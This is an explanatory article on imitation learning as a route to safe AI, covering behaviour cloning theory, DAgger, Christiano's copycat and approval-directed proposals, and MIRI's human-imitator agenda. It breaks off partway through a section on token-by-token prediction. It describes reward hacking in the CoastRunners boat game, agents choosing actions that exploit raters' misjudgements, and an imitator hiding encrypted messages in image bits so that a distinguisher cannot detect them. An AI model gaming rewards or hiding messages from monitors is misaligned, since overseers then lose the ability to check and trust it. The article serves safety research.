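# Training AI to imitate humans: an early route to safe AI, and what became of it in large language models

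## What it means to train a machine to imitate people

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. Someone drives a car or moves a robot arm, a computer records what that person saw and did, and training adjusts a model until it tends to do the same in the same circumstances. The person is usually called the demonstrator, though much of the technical literature uses "expert" regardless of the person's skill. The method is decades old and still heavily used. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) reports that large-scale robot control relies mainly on it.

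Between about 2015 and 2022, imitation was also studied as a way to make AI safe. Several researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, asked whether a machine trained to do only what a person would do might be safe for that reason. Language models then made this close to a practical question, because they begin by learning to predict text written mostly by people.

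### Fitting a model to recorded actions

A policy is a rule for acting. For each situation, or state, s, it gives a probability π(a | s) to every available action a. The demonstrator has a policy too, but nobody can write it down, so the training data are records that each pair a state with the action the person took there. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses these records to train a model to predict the action from the state. It doesn't measure whether the action turned out well. This is often an attraction, because good behaviour can be far easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

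The standard score for a guess is the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the demonstrator did. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.36 when p is 0.7, 2.30 when p is 0.1, 4.61 when p is 0.01, and infinite when p is 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all the records.

Suppose a driver meets the same obstacle ten times, brakes seven times, steers left twice and steers right once. Here are three models of that driver:

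| Model | Brake | Left | Right | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the driver | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Knows nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Nearly always brakes | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.40 |

A score that counted only how often the model's most probable action was right would rate the first and third models equally. Log loss ranks the third last, behind the model that gives every action equal probability, because three times in ten the third model gave almost all its probability to the wrong action. No model can average below 0.80 on these records, and only one that matches the driver's own frequencies achieves that minimum. A well-trained copy of this driver therefore brakes seven times in ten and occasionally swerves, as the driver did.

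The floor of 0.80 comes from the driver's own variability. What a model scores above the floor (0.30 for the second, 0.59 for the third) is the KL divergence from the driver to the model, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(driver ‖ model) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ),

with p for the driver's probabilities and q for the model's. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) writes behaviour cloning in this form: minimizing log loss is the same, up to a constant, as minimizing the KL divergence from demonstrator to model, averaged over the states the demonstrator visited.

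KL(driver ‖ model) penalizes the model heavily for leaving out things the driver does, but only lightly for adding things the driver would never do. If the model gives 1% of its probability to something the driver would never do, its average loss rises by only about 0.01. This is a problem for anyone who wants a safe copy, because a rare act that no person would commit barely affects the score. The reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ driver), would be infinite for such an act, but computing it requires the probability that the driver would have given to the model's action, which the recordings do not contain.

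Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, trace another fault to the same choice of divergence. When people do a task in several distinct ways, cloning often blends them. If half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, and the model can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles, the best-fitting curve is centered on an angle that steers into the tree.

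### The same boat race, copied and rewarded

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need a demonstrator. The system tries actions and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, whether or not a person would have taken them.

The boat-racing game CoastRunners shows how different the results of the two methods can be. Most people try to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes what happened when they trained an RL agent on the game, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each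 pass for when they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way round the track, it averaged 20% more points than human players.

A model can instead be trained on recordings of people playing the same game. Its training signal then depends on what a person would do from the boat's current position, and a person heads for the finish. Nobody has to foresee that the boat might circle in the lagoon and subtract points for it. Clark and Amodei put learning from demonstrations first among their suggested remedies for this reason.

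Rewarding the wrong thing may be harmless in a video game, but the worry was that the same mistake would become dangerous as systems improved. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. A weak system will mostly do what its designers had in mind, because it can't find ways to cheat. A stronger one searches more widely and finds more ways to earn the reward without doing what they wanted. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which presented a way to infer the reward from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, warned that "getting the complex goal a bit wrong" could lead to dangerous behaviour. Imitation appealed to people who expected AI systems eventually to outthink their designers, because it didn't require anyone to specify a goal, and a good copy of a person should fail roughly as people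 fail.

The boat race also shows a drawback of imitation. There is no particular reason to expect a faithful copy of human players to beat them, and in many tasks everyone wants the higher score. The safety claim also depends on the copy being faithful in situations where a mistake would be serious, not just on average over the recordings.

Imitation was more common in machine learning than the safety discussion suggested. Paul Christiano's blog post *How common is imitation?* (2016) called it "a dominant training paradigm", though people did not usually think of it that way. Object recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copied translators, and transcription systems copied transcribers. Christiano named RL and game-playing AI as exceptions, and thought that safety researchers gave them more attention than the field as a whole did. Even in RL,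 people were already turning to imitation because rewards were hard to define.

Christiano also wrote in the post that the trouble with scaling up such methods was that "they may simply stop working and so be replaced or augmented", not that they would become dangerous. The examples support this well enough for narrow systems, since an image labeller at the limit of its abilities mislabels images. But this is only partly reassuring, because if the replacement is a system trained on results, the lagoon problem returns.

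### Errors that compound

Well before the safety debate began, roboticists knew that mistakes can compound when a machine learns by copying. Ordinary prediction assumes that the examples a model sees in use resemble those it trained on. A policy, meaning a model that chooses actions, breaks this assumption because its actions determine what it sees next. If a model trained to copy a careful driver drifts half a metre to the right, it sees a view of the road that the driver never produced. It has no data for that view, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, which can take it even further from its training data. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the same problem in a language model that learns from another model's text, where one early mistake that the teacher never makes carries the student ever further from anything it trained on.

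Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a size on the effect. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the copier's error rate per step in the states that the demonstrator visits. Then the copier's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

T² · ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because a slip at step t can spoil every remaining step, which adds up to about T − t bad steps. Multiplying that by ε and summing over all t gives roughly εT²/2, which is within the bound. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100. A hundred steps can't include more than 100 bad ones, so the bound guarantees nothing for a copier that is right 99 times in 100. But it is only an upper limit. If one slip ruins everything after it, the average is about 37 bad steps, and a copier that can recover from its slips will do much better.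 On some tasks, though, the number of extra bad steps does grow with the square of T.

A year's worth of further work by the same researchers produced the standard remedy.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) named the method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It starts with plain cloning. Then the copier runs the task itself, mistakes included, and the demonstrator labels each state it reached with the right action. The copier trains again on these labels and the original records together, and the cycle repeats. Over the rounds, the data come to cover the states that the copier's own errors lead to.

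The bound then becomes u·T·ε, where ε is the error rate on the copier's own runs and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the final cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In the proof, the copier acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator finishes the run. Moving the handover one step later adds at most u times the copier's chance of error at that step to the expected cost, so moving it from the start of the run to the end, T steps in all, adds at most u·T·ε. If the demonstrator can recover quickly from any error, u is about 1, and the bound in the example above falls from 100 to 1.

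Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A person supplied the steering, and a simple linear controller learned it from a shrunken image of the screen. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, a planning program gave the demonstrations. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so it never showed how to get free when right up against one, and the cloned Mario got stuck there. DAgger's data included those moments, and its Mario learned to get free. DAgger helped only slightly in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, where a past error only puts one wrong letter among the inputs. It got 85.5% of characters correct, against 83.6% for plain cloning.

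DAgger requires the demonstrator to stay available and judge situations they would never have got into. The corrections also come only after the run. A kart that falls off the track is put back in the middle of it, but some errors can't be recovered from, and these matter most to anyone interested in imitation for safety. With such errors, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage over plain copying.

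### When log loss avoids the quadratic growth

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that part of the penalty for plain copying over long tasks came from how earlier theory scored the copier. For more than a decade, researchers had usually taken the earlier results to mean that plain copying is inherently worse over long tasks. The score was the share of steps on which copier and demonstrator disagreed. With n recorded runs, this share could be guaranteed to be of order 1/n, however long the runs were. Multiplying by T², where T is the number of steps in a run, gave a bound of order T²/n on how much worse the copier performed than the demonstrator.

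Log loss makes better use of the same recordings. Added up over a run, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions. Minimizing it therefore fits entire runs, and the chance that the copier departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run shrinks like 1/n. This chance is the same whether one checks the copier's runs or the demonstrator's, because the two are identical up to the first departure. A run costs at most T, so the extra cost is now of order T/n. If the chance of any departure in a 100-step task is 1%, the expected extra cost is at most 1, the same as DAgger's, without anyone correcting the copier. The T²ε theorem still holds, but log loss achieves a smaller ε with the same number of runs.

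The result requires that the demonstrator always take the same action in the same state, that the family of models contain the demonstrator's exact policy, and that one set of parameters serve for every step (as in most modern networks). If the demonstrator's choices vary at random, the number of runs needed can grow with T² again, and Foster and colleagues proved that no method avoids this in general, even if it questions the demonstrator during training. Their experiments mostly supported the theory. On a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably widen the gap between copier and demonstrator. The gap did widen on a language-like task of closing brackets in the right order. They attributed this to longer strings needing a more complex network.

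People fail the first condition, and presumably the second, since it is hard to believe that any network can reproduce a person's policy exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when the second fails. Even if the family includes a model very close to the demonstrator, minimising log loss can select a different one whose error grows with the length of the sequence, and no objective that simply adds up a loss for each step can fully avoid this. The result applies to language models because next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning. Errors can grow much faster when the task is physical movement. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some smooth, apparently harmless control problems, a simple copier's error grows exponentially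 with the length of the task, while for discrete tokens the growth is at most polynomial.

It is less clear than the theory might suggest how much of the trouble in real systems comes from compounding errors. Many robot policies work best when they carry out a short burst of actions without taking in new observations, and the usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on a simulated furniture-assembly task in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. DAgger-style corrections changed the advantage of these bursts much less than replacing a demonstrator who acted from memory with one who responded only to the present scene. Human demonstrators always use memory to some degree, while most of these robots see only the last frame or two. When the policies were given a long enough history,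 the advantage disappeared.

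## Christiano's copycat agent, 2015–2016

Compounding errors make a copier worse at its task than the person it learned from. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, was more interested in what a copier would never do. *Against mimicry*, a post from his blog on AI control that survives on the website Arbital, describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it. Christiano thought the idea was more sensible than it first appears, but still seriously flawed.

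A copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If its user wouldn't plot to take over the world, neither will the copycat, and we can see this without a theory of the agent's goals. Its predictions may not even have to be very good. In another post on Arbital, Christiano argued that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that killing the user is not something the user would do.

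Christiano thought some objections were fairly easy to answer. One was that it isn't obvious what a person would do "in the AI's situation", since a person is not a robot arm. He proposed letting the user operate the AI by remote control, so that the user's outputs have exactly the same format as the AI's. The user will still know things that the AI's sensors don't pick up, but the AI can predict the user's behaviour from whatever readings it has. The resulting imitation can lose something important. If a driver brakes whenever a horn sounds, and the AI has only a camera, the best it can do is brake at random, about as often as horns sound.

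The user may also be bad at the task. Robot controllers were already doing things that a person operating the robot by hand would find very difficult. For such tasks, Christiano suggested giving the user help from other AI systems and having the agent copy what the user and those systems do together. The predictor can still contain ordinary AI techniques, even if predicting a person seems a roundabout way to solve the problems that people solve. A planning algorithm, for example, may help predict which plan a person will follow.

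### The robot that stacks blocks too slowly

Christiano took seriously the objection that people and machines have different abilities. Even a machine that outdoes people in many ways will fall short of them in others, so most realistic systems won't be able to copy a person exactly in any rich domain. The training objective determines where the copy differs from the original.

In Christiano's example, a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only by taking 10 seconds. It is, however, perfectly good at failing, and its failures look almost exactly like the person's. Treating the failures as identical, here is how two possible robots compare with the person:

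| Measure | Always fails | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same thing as the person | 5% | 0% |
| KL(robot ‖ person) | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | infinite |
| Best accuracy in telling robot from person | 97.5% | 100% |
| KL(person ‖ robot) | infinite | infinite |

The robot that always fails matches the person one time in twenty, because the person fails that often. The slow stacker never matches, because the person never takes 10 seconds. The KL divergence from robot to person is ln(1/0.05), or ln 20, for the robot that always fails, and infinite for the slow stacker, because the person has zero probability of producing its outcome.

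The accuracy figures assume a judge who sees one attempt, equally likely to be the robot's or the person's. Against the robot that always fails, the judge should answer "person" after a fast stack and "robot" after a collapse. This answer is wrong only when the person made the attempt and failed, which happens 2.5% of the time. Against the slow stacker, the judge is never wrong. By all three measures, the robot that always fails is the best available copy of the person, even though the person nearly always succeeds.

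Log loss corresponds to the last row of the table. Both robots have infinite loss, since neither ever does what the person does 95% of the time. If each robot instead manages a fast stack by luck once in a hundred attempts, the losses become finite, but log loss wrongly favors the robot that usually fails. A robot that fails the other 99 times has an average log loss of 4.38, while one that fails once and stacks slowly 98 times has an average of 4.61. Slow stacking raises the loss because it takes probability away from failing, which the person sometimes does, and gives it to something the person never does.

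The user wants this robot to stack the blocks successfully and slowly. In the ways the user cares about, a slow stack is closer to a fast one than a collapse is, but none of the scores reflects this, and Christiano saw no easy and principled way to make them do so. The copycat's promise therefore fails in two ways. An imperfect copy comes with no guarantee that it won't do things its user wouldn't, and in the block example "we don't even want such a guarantee".

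Michael Cohen, a researcher who favoured imitation, replied in 2019 that a good enough approximation to ideal sequence prediction should do what we want. Such a predictor could fail as the robot does if it had too few examples or approximated ideal prediction badly. Otherwise it would learn every human ability it was capable of learning. Cohen thought the remaining complaint, that we really just want the robot to get the blocks stacked, was only a wish for safe and capable AI in general.

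This reply is stronger than the block example suggests, because in Christiano's setup the person demonstrates by controlling the robot's arm remotely, and so can't show it a 3-second stack that the arm is incapable of. Any remaining shortfall is in the predictor, which may not work out the right commands quickly enough, and more data and computing power should reduce it. But Christiano was worried about an agent that is strong enough to be useful and still too weak to copy its user exactly, and Cohen's exception for bad approximations covers that case. Log loss doesn't take into account which of such an agent's errors the user would mind least.

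Christiano thought the most obvious response was to go back to maximizing an objective. The system could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or it could maximize a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He called this sensible, and the only response that anyone really understood. But it brings back some of the problems that imitation was meant to avoid, so he looked for a way to fix imitation instead.

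### Meeting halfway

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* (2015) proposes fixing this by having the person demonstrate the task in a way the machine can copy. Christiano described it as a game with three players. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system learning the task, and Eva is another AI system that looks at their work and guesses which of them produced it. The game builds on generative adversarial models, in which one model learns to produce outputs that another can't tell from real data. Christiano's addition is that Hugh, who produces the real data, cooperates with Arthur.

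Hugh must always carry out the task, and within that limit he tries to make Eva think he is Arthur. Arthur's training contains nothing about the task and rewards Arthur only when Eva mistakes its work for Hugh's.

In the block example, Hugh starts by stacking in 3 seconds, and Eva learns to attribute fast stacks to Hugh. Arthur can't stack that fast. So Hugh slows down to 10 seconds, and speed no longer separates them. If Arthur knocks the pile over, Eva can still identify it, because Hugh always succeeds. Arthur's only way to pass for Hugh is now to stack the blocks slowly, which is what the user wanted. (Hugh's occasional failures have to go, since the rules don't allow them.)

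Arthur can learn whatever lies in what Christiano called the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection contains no way of moving. Suppose the game has settled and Arthur still fails. Hugh always succeeds, and Christiano assumed that Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell Hugh from Arthur. Eva's rule then divides the ways of doing the task into a set it attributes to Hugh and a set it attributes to Arthur. Arthur can't learn any method in Hugh's set, or it would have fooled Eva, and Hugh can't learn any method in Arthur's. When Eva can learn no such division, the players can't get stuck, and Arthur learns the task without anyone having to write down what counts as success.

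The safety argument is that the game never rewards anyone for results in the outside world. Only Hugh looks for effective ways to do the task, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Eva may add some protection, because Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic. If Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it will attribute the action to Arthur, and Arthur's training will discourage it. This protection doesn't extend to catastrophic actions that Eva can't recognize.

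Playing the game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time, so Christiano proposed that the system normally carry out Arthur's action without playing it. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake, the system pauses before acting. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's choice, learns from Eva how it will judge, and chooses his own action. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which is Hugh's. If Eva is right, it gains 1 point and Arthur loses 1. If Eva is wrong, Arthur gains 1 point and Eva loses 1. Arthur chooses every action as though it will be checked.

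Hugh's role is demanding, because he has to do the task, understand what Eva has learned, and adjust his behaviour to suit. Christiano suggested that Hugh could learn by trial and error from detailed feedback, or that Eva could be a transparent model or explain its judgements. Cohen wrote in 2019 that the scheme seemed to get the worst of both worlds, or at least to do no better than imitation. That seems right for a predictor good enough to copy Hugh as he is, since Hugh would be holding himself back for nothing. But his restraint lets the slow robot stack blocks it would otherwise knock over.

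### The star that only people collect

Much of this game already existed in robotics. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine to learn highway driving from demonstrations. They knew how to drive, but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well, with the right weights on following distance, speed, lane changes and everything else. Repeating an expert's path wouldn't work either, because the traffic is different each time.

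They assumed that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane:

R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w the unknown weights. For any policy π, let μ(π) be the expected total of each feature over a run, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is then w · μ(π). If the learner's feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its reward is within ε of the expert's for every permitted choice of weights (those whose absolute values sum to at most 1), so nobody has to find the true ones.

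The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. When no weights give the expert a margin above ε, some random mixture of the collected policies has feature totals within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

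In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano called the correspondence between Abbeel and Ng's method and his game "essentially perfect". The expert is Hugh, the reinforcement learner is Arthur, and the step that finds the weights is Eva, since weights that favour the expert over every other policy can be used to tell them apart. The method uses rewards internally but is still imitation, because it never does better than the expert and reproduces every quirk of the expert's that the features can measure. Abbeel and Ng also had Eva learn to separate the expert from all of Arthur's earlier policies, not just the latest. Christiano's game needs something similar, because otherwise Arthur and Eva could cycle through the same strategies indefinitely.

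The schemes differ when the learner can't match the expert. Abbeel and Ng assumed their reinforcement learner can do as well as the expert on any weighting of the features. Christiano imagined a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. Eva may then learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". An AI trained against that rule chases stars it can't get and may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as high as the person. Under Christiano's proposal, the player inspects Eva's rule, which may only require reading the weights if the model is linear. The player then stops collecting stars but keeps playing for points, so Eva has to find some other difference.

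Other differences would be harder to remove. For example, the AI may move through the game in ways that a person finds difficult to reproduce. Christiano suggested that the player could steer an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", so that the movements don't look distinctively human. He also observed that researchers already meet their systems halfway, without calling it that, by choosing tasks that available systems can manage and demonstrating methods that those systems can copy.

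Christiano thought AI trained to mimic humans could go beyond human ability, since the demonstrators can use AI themselves. Many safety researchers had dismissed mimicry because this seemed impossible. He thought the main problem was that learning to imitate is often harder than achieving the same goal by other means, but he didn't expect it to get radically worse as AI improved.

### Rating actions instead of demonstrating them

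Christiano's other proposal does not require the person to demonstrate anything. In *Approval-directed agents*, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This agent handles the blocks easily because Hugh would rate a slow stack well above a collapsed pile, even though he never stacks slowly himself.

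The copycat needs a person who can do the task through the AI's controls, while an approval-directed agent needs a person who can judge a proposed action, which is often easier. Both kinds of human input can be expensive. *Learn policies or goals?*, another of the Arbital posts, records the objection that data about the world and human goals is already plentiful, while these methods require specialist demonstrations or feedback on individual decisions.

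Hugh can judge well without knowing everything. Suppose Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. *Abstract approval-direction* (2015) points out that Hugh needn't know which box that is. He only has to work out which is more likely to hold the diamond, given what Arthur knows. But he must still understand everything relevant that Arthur understands, which becomes difficult as Arthur improves.

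Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by rating needless caution almost as highly as a safe crossing. If he rates needless caution 0.995, staying off the bridge has a slightly higher expected rating than crossing.

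An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of them is less capable. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. But the ratings are mostly hypothetical, and Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after hours of thought or with powerful computers to help. Hugh can also rate small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, and a system that makes billions of approved small decisions could be much smarter than he is. Christiano also expected mistakes to be fairly mild. If an apathetic Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly, and people would soon notice.

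The greater danger is that Arthur chooses whichever action scores highest. Among enough possible actions, some will score well because Hugh misjudges them. A copycat would take such an action only if Hugh would, but an approval-directed agent selects for them. Taylor et al. (2016), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the example of a system that learns to write novels and plagiarizes one. Even a person more intelligent than the system may not notice, because plagiarism can be easier to commit than to detect. In a comment on Arbital, Ryan Carey warned that optimizing, rather than sampling from what people do, could lead to extreme actions that nobody had foreseen, some of them possibly catastrophic. Christiano acknowledged that an agent trained on actual ratings might find actions that distort the judgement of anyone who looks at them, and that some safety researchers considered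 this fatal to the idea.

Christiano hoped to avoid the problem by making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. Such an agent wouldn't search for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search. But Christiano didn't know whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without introducing goals inside it, and he thought this was probably the most important question to follow up.

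It was still open in 2026, when *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* tried to keep the idea without the training methods that Christiano later attached to it. The essay builds on a distinction Abram Demski drew in 2018. Hugh would rate a plan to brainwash him highly after being brainwashed but very low now, so the agent should judge its plans by what the present Hugh would think of them. But no person can inspect the billions of plans an advanced agent might consider, so a learned model of Hugh has to do it, and that model may be wrong about him. Even an accurate model would be of little help with a plan that uses scientific concepts Hugh has never heard of. The essay gives a partial precedent, people who are honest out of pride and wouldn't trick someone they admire into thinking them honest, but it doesn't solve either problem.

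## MIRI's problem of robust human imitation, 2016

Christiano put his ideas forward in informal posts, but imitation soon became part of the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked mainly on the theory of safe AI. MIRI (2016) announced in May that half its team would spend at least a year on how to make advanced AI safe if it came from methods like those already in use. The third of the agenda's eight topics was how to train "human-imitators". MIRI credited Christiano and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky with many of the initial ideas.

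*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the full agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a system that receives a question x in ordinary language and must produce the sort of answer y that one particular person would give. The system has a large collection of questions that this person has already answered, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The problem is how to train it with a statistical guarantee that it will eventually give good answers robustly.

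Writing a safe general-purpose objective by hand seemed impossibly difficult to Taylor and colleagues. Learning the objective from people was not obviously better, because it is hard to be confident that a system has learned people's real goals and not something superficially similar. One safeguard is for the system to consult a person whenever its training data leave the right action unclear. Taylor and colleagues extended this by making the person's advice the whole objective: "do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think". They argued that if a system pursued this objective correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had the system's abilities. This is reassuring only to the extent that the person would use those abilities well.

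The objective would also have to rule out strange methods, such as operating on the trusted human's brain to find out what they would have done. Taylor and colleagues therefore wanted a measurable score that improves whenever the imitation does.

MIRI's researchers also doubted that imitation would work for difficult tasks. To copy an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. MIRI was blunter in *New paper*, the blog post that introduced the agenda. It described imitation as giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI in exchange for "milder failure modes", but added that strict imitation "probably isn't efficiently implementable".

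The doubt is strongest for an exact copy, which has to reproduce the engineer's phrasing, false starts and mistakes as well as the engine. A rougher copy could leave out most of that, but then the score would have to reflect which parts matter. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an index of topics in the field, lists as a separate open problem whether imitators would be more efficient if the score gave more weight to the aspects of behaviour people care about. Christiano's block-stacking robot had the same difficulty.

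### Sudoku puzzles and cat pictures

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two ways to train such a system. In the first, which is adversarial, an imitator tries to pass for the person and a distinguisher tries to tell the two apart. This is similar to Christiano's game, except that the person just answers and doesn't adapt to the machine.

An advantage of this method is that failure is often obvious. Suppose the person always solves Sudoku puzzles correctly and the imitator can't. The distinguisher can easily check a completed grid even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle, so it identifies the imitator's attempts, and the designers can see that the imitation is bad. The method also doesn't penalize an imitator for how it produces its answers, so an imitator can score well by running any efficient program that behaves as the person does.

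The weakness is that the imitator only has to match what the distinguisher can detect. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a distinguisher that understands grammar but not content, which would train an imitator to write grammatical answers that needn't be correct. A better distinguisher would fix that, but there are some differences that no distinguisher can detect.

In Arbital's example, the imitator imitates a person who produces photos of cat drawings. A digital photo stores the brightness of each point as a number, and changing the last binary digit makes no visible difference. In an ordinary photo these last digits are close to random. The imitator could replace them with an encrypted message, which also looks random to anyone without the key to decrypt it. In a version Taylor and colleagues described, the imitator encrypts the message with a third party's public key. The distinguisher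 can know this key too, because it can't be used to decrypt the message. The distinguisher then has no effective way to tell which pictures contain messages, even if it is more intelligent than the imitator.

Adversarial training neither rewards nor discourages hidden messages, so an imitator that has come to pursue some other goal could use them to serve that goal without lowering its score. In a 2016 talk that appeared as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor asked whether the distinguisher has to be smarter than the imitator, and if so, by how much. The encryption example suggests that no amount is enough. Letting the distinguisher look inside the imitator wouldn't work, because anyone who can see the imitator's internal state already knows which answers are the machine's. A commenter on *A possible training procedure for human imitators*, a post on the same problem,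 thought this kind of openness was the best bet for systems that seek a person's approval.

### Scoring the answer the person gave

The second method, which Arbital calls retrodiction, has no distinguisher. The imitator receives the question and produces a probability distribution over possible answers. Its score is the log of the probability it assigned to the person's actual answer.

Hiding a message now raises a model's log loss. Take 20 of those last digits in a photo, and suppose that all 1,048,576 possible patterns are equally likely in the person's photos. A model that matches the person has a log loss of 20 · ln 2, or 13.86, on these digits. Another model uses half its probability to write an encrypted message, with a different pattern for each photo, and spreads the other half evenly. The digits from either model look random to the distinguisher. But the second model gives nearly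 every pattern half the probability it should, and the person's real digits almost never match the message, so its average loss is higher, at 14.56. A model that always writes a message has infinite loss if the person's digits ever differ from the message.

A model with the lowest possible loss matches the person's probabilities. When the model is used, a random-number generator picks the output from those probabilities, so the model cannot choose the digits. But rare messages still add very little to the loss, as rare bad actions did in the driver example.

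Retrodiction has a computational problem that adversarial training avoids. A program may produce answers just as the person does without giving any practical way to work out how probable a given answer was. *A possible training procedure for human imitators* begins with a simple solution, which is to predict the person's text one bit at a time and multiply the probabilities. The post warns that this might be computationally harder than producing text that passes for the person's, and suggests an extension that lets the model first generate some hidden structure A, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, and then turn it into text S by a fixed rule f. The probability of the text is the sum over all the structures that yield it:

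P(S) = Σ p(A), over every A with f(A) = S.

There may be too many structures to add up, so a second part of the system takes the finished text and draws structures that could have produced it, each with probability q(A). The average of p(A)/q(A) over many draws estimates P(S).

For example, "old men and women" has two readings, depending on whether the women are old. Suppose the model generates the first structure with probability 0.0006 and the second with probability 0.0002, so the phrase has probability 0.0008. If the system proposes each structure half the time, the ratios are 0.0006/0.5 = 0.0012 and 0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004, which average 0.0008. If it overlooks the second structure and always proposes the first, the estimate is 0.0006. Overlooking structures can only lower the average, so the model can't get a better score, on average, by explaining the text badly. Arbital calls the method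 retrodiction because the system has to show in hindsight that the real answer was probable.

A commenter on the post thought the scheme looked much like a variational autoencoder, then a leading kind of generative model, and asked whether a model might be capable of some behaviour that it could not learn to imitate this way. This could happen if a person picks two large secret primes and writes down only their product. A program can easily do the same, but to give it credit for the person's actual product, the training procedure has to recover the two primes, which is far harder than multiplying them. More generally, Taylor and colleagues wrote that variational autoencoders can efficiently imitate a person only with "reversible" algorithms, a limitation they considered fairly strict.

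Retrodiction also makes it hard to tell whether a model is good in absolute terms. Suppose the person's task is to make up a completed Sudoku grid, and they choose with equal probability among the roughly 6.7 × 10²¹ valid grids. A perfect copy has an average log loss of 50.3. A model that produces invalid grids four times out of five, but is otherwise a perfect copy, has an average loss of 51.9. A distinguisher that checks the rows, columns and boxes would tell this model from the person 90% of the time. The designers couldn't detect the problem from the log loss alone, because they usually don't know how variable the person is and so can't rule out that 51.9 is the best possible loss.

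### One token at a time

Later language models made the simple solution practical. They divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use the fact that the probability of any sequence is a product of conditional probabilities. For an answer y made up of tokens y₁, …, y_T to a question x,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

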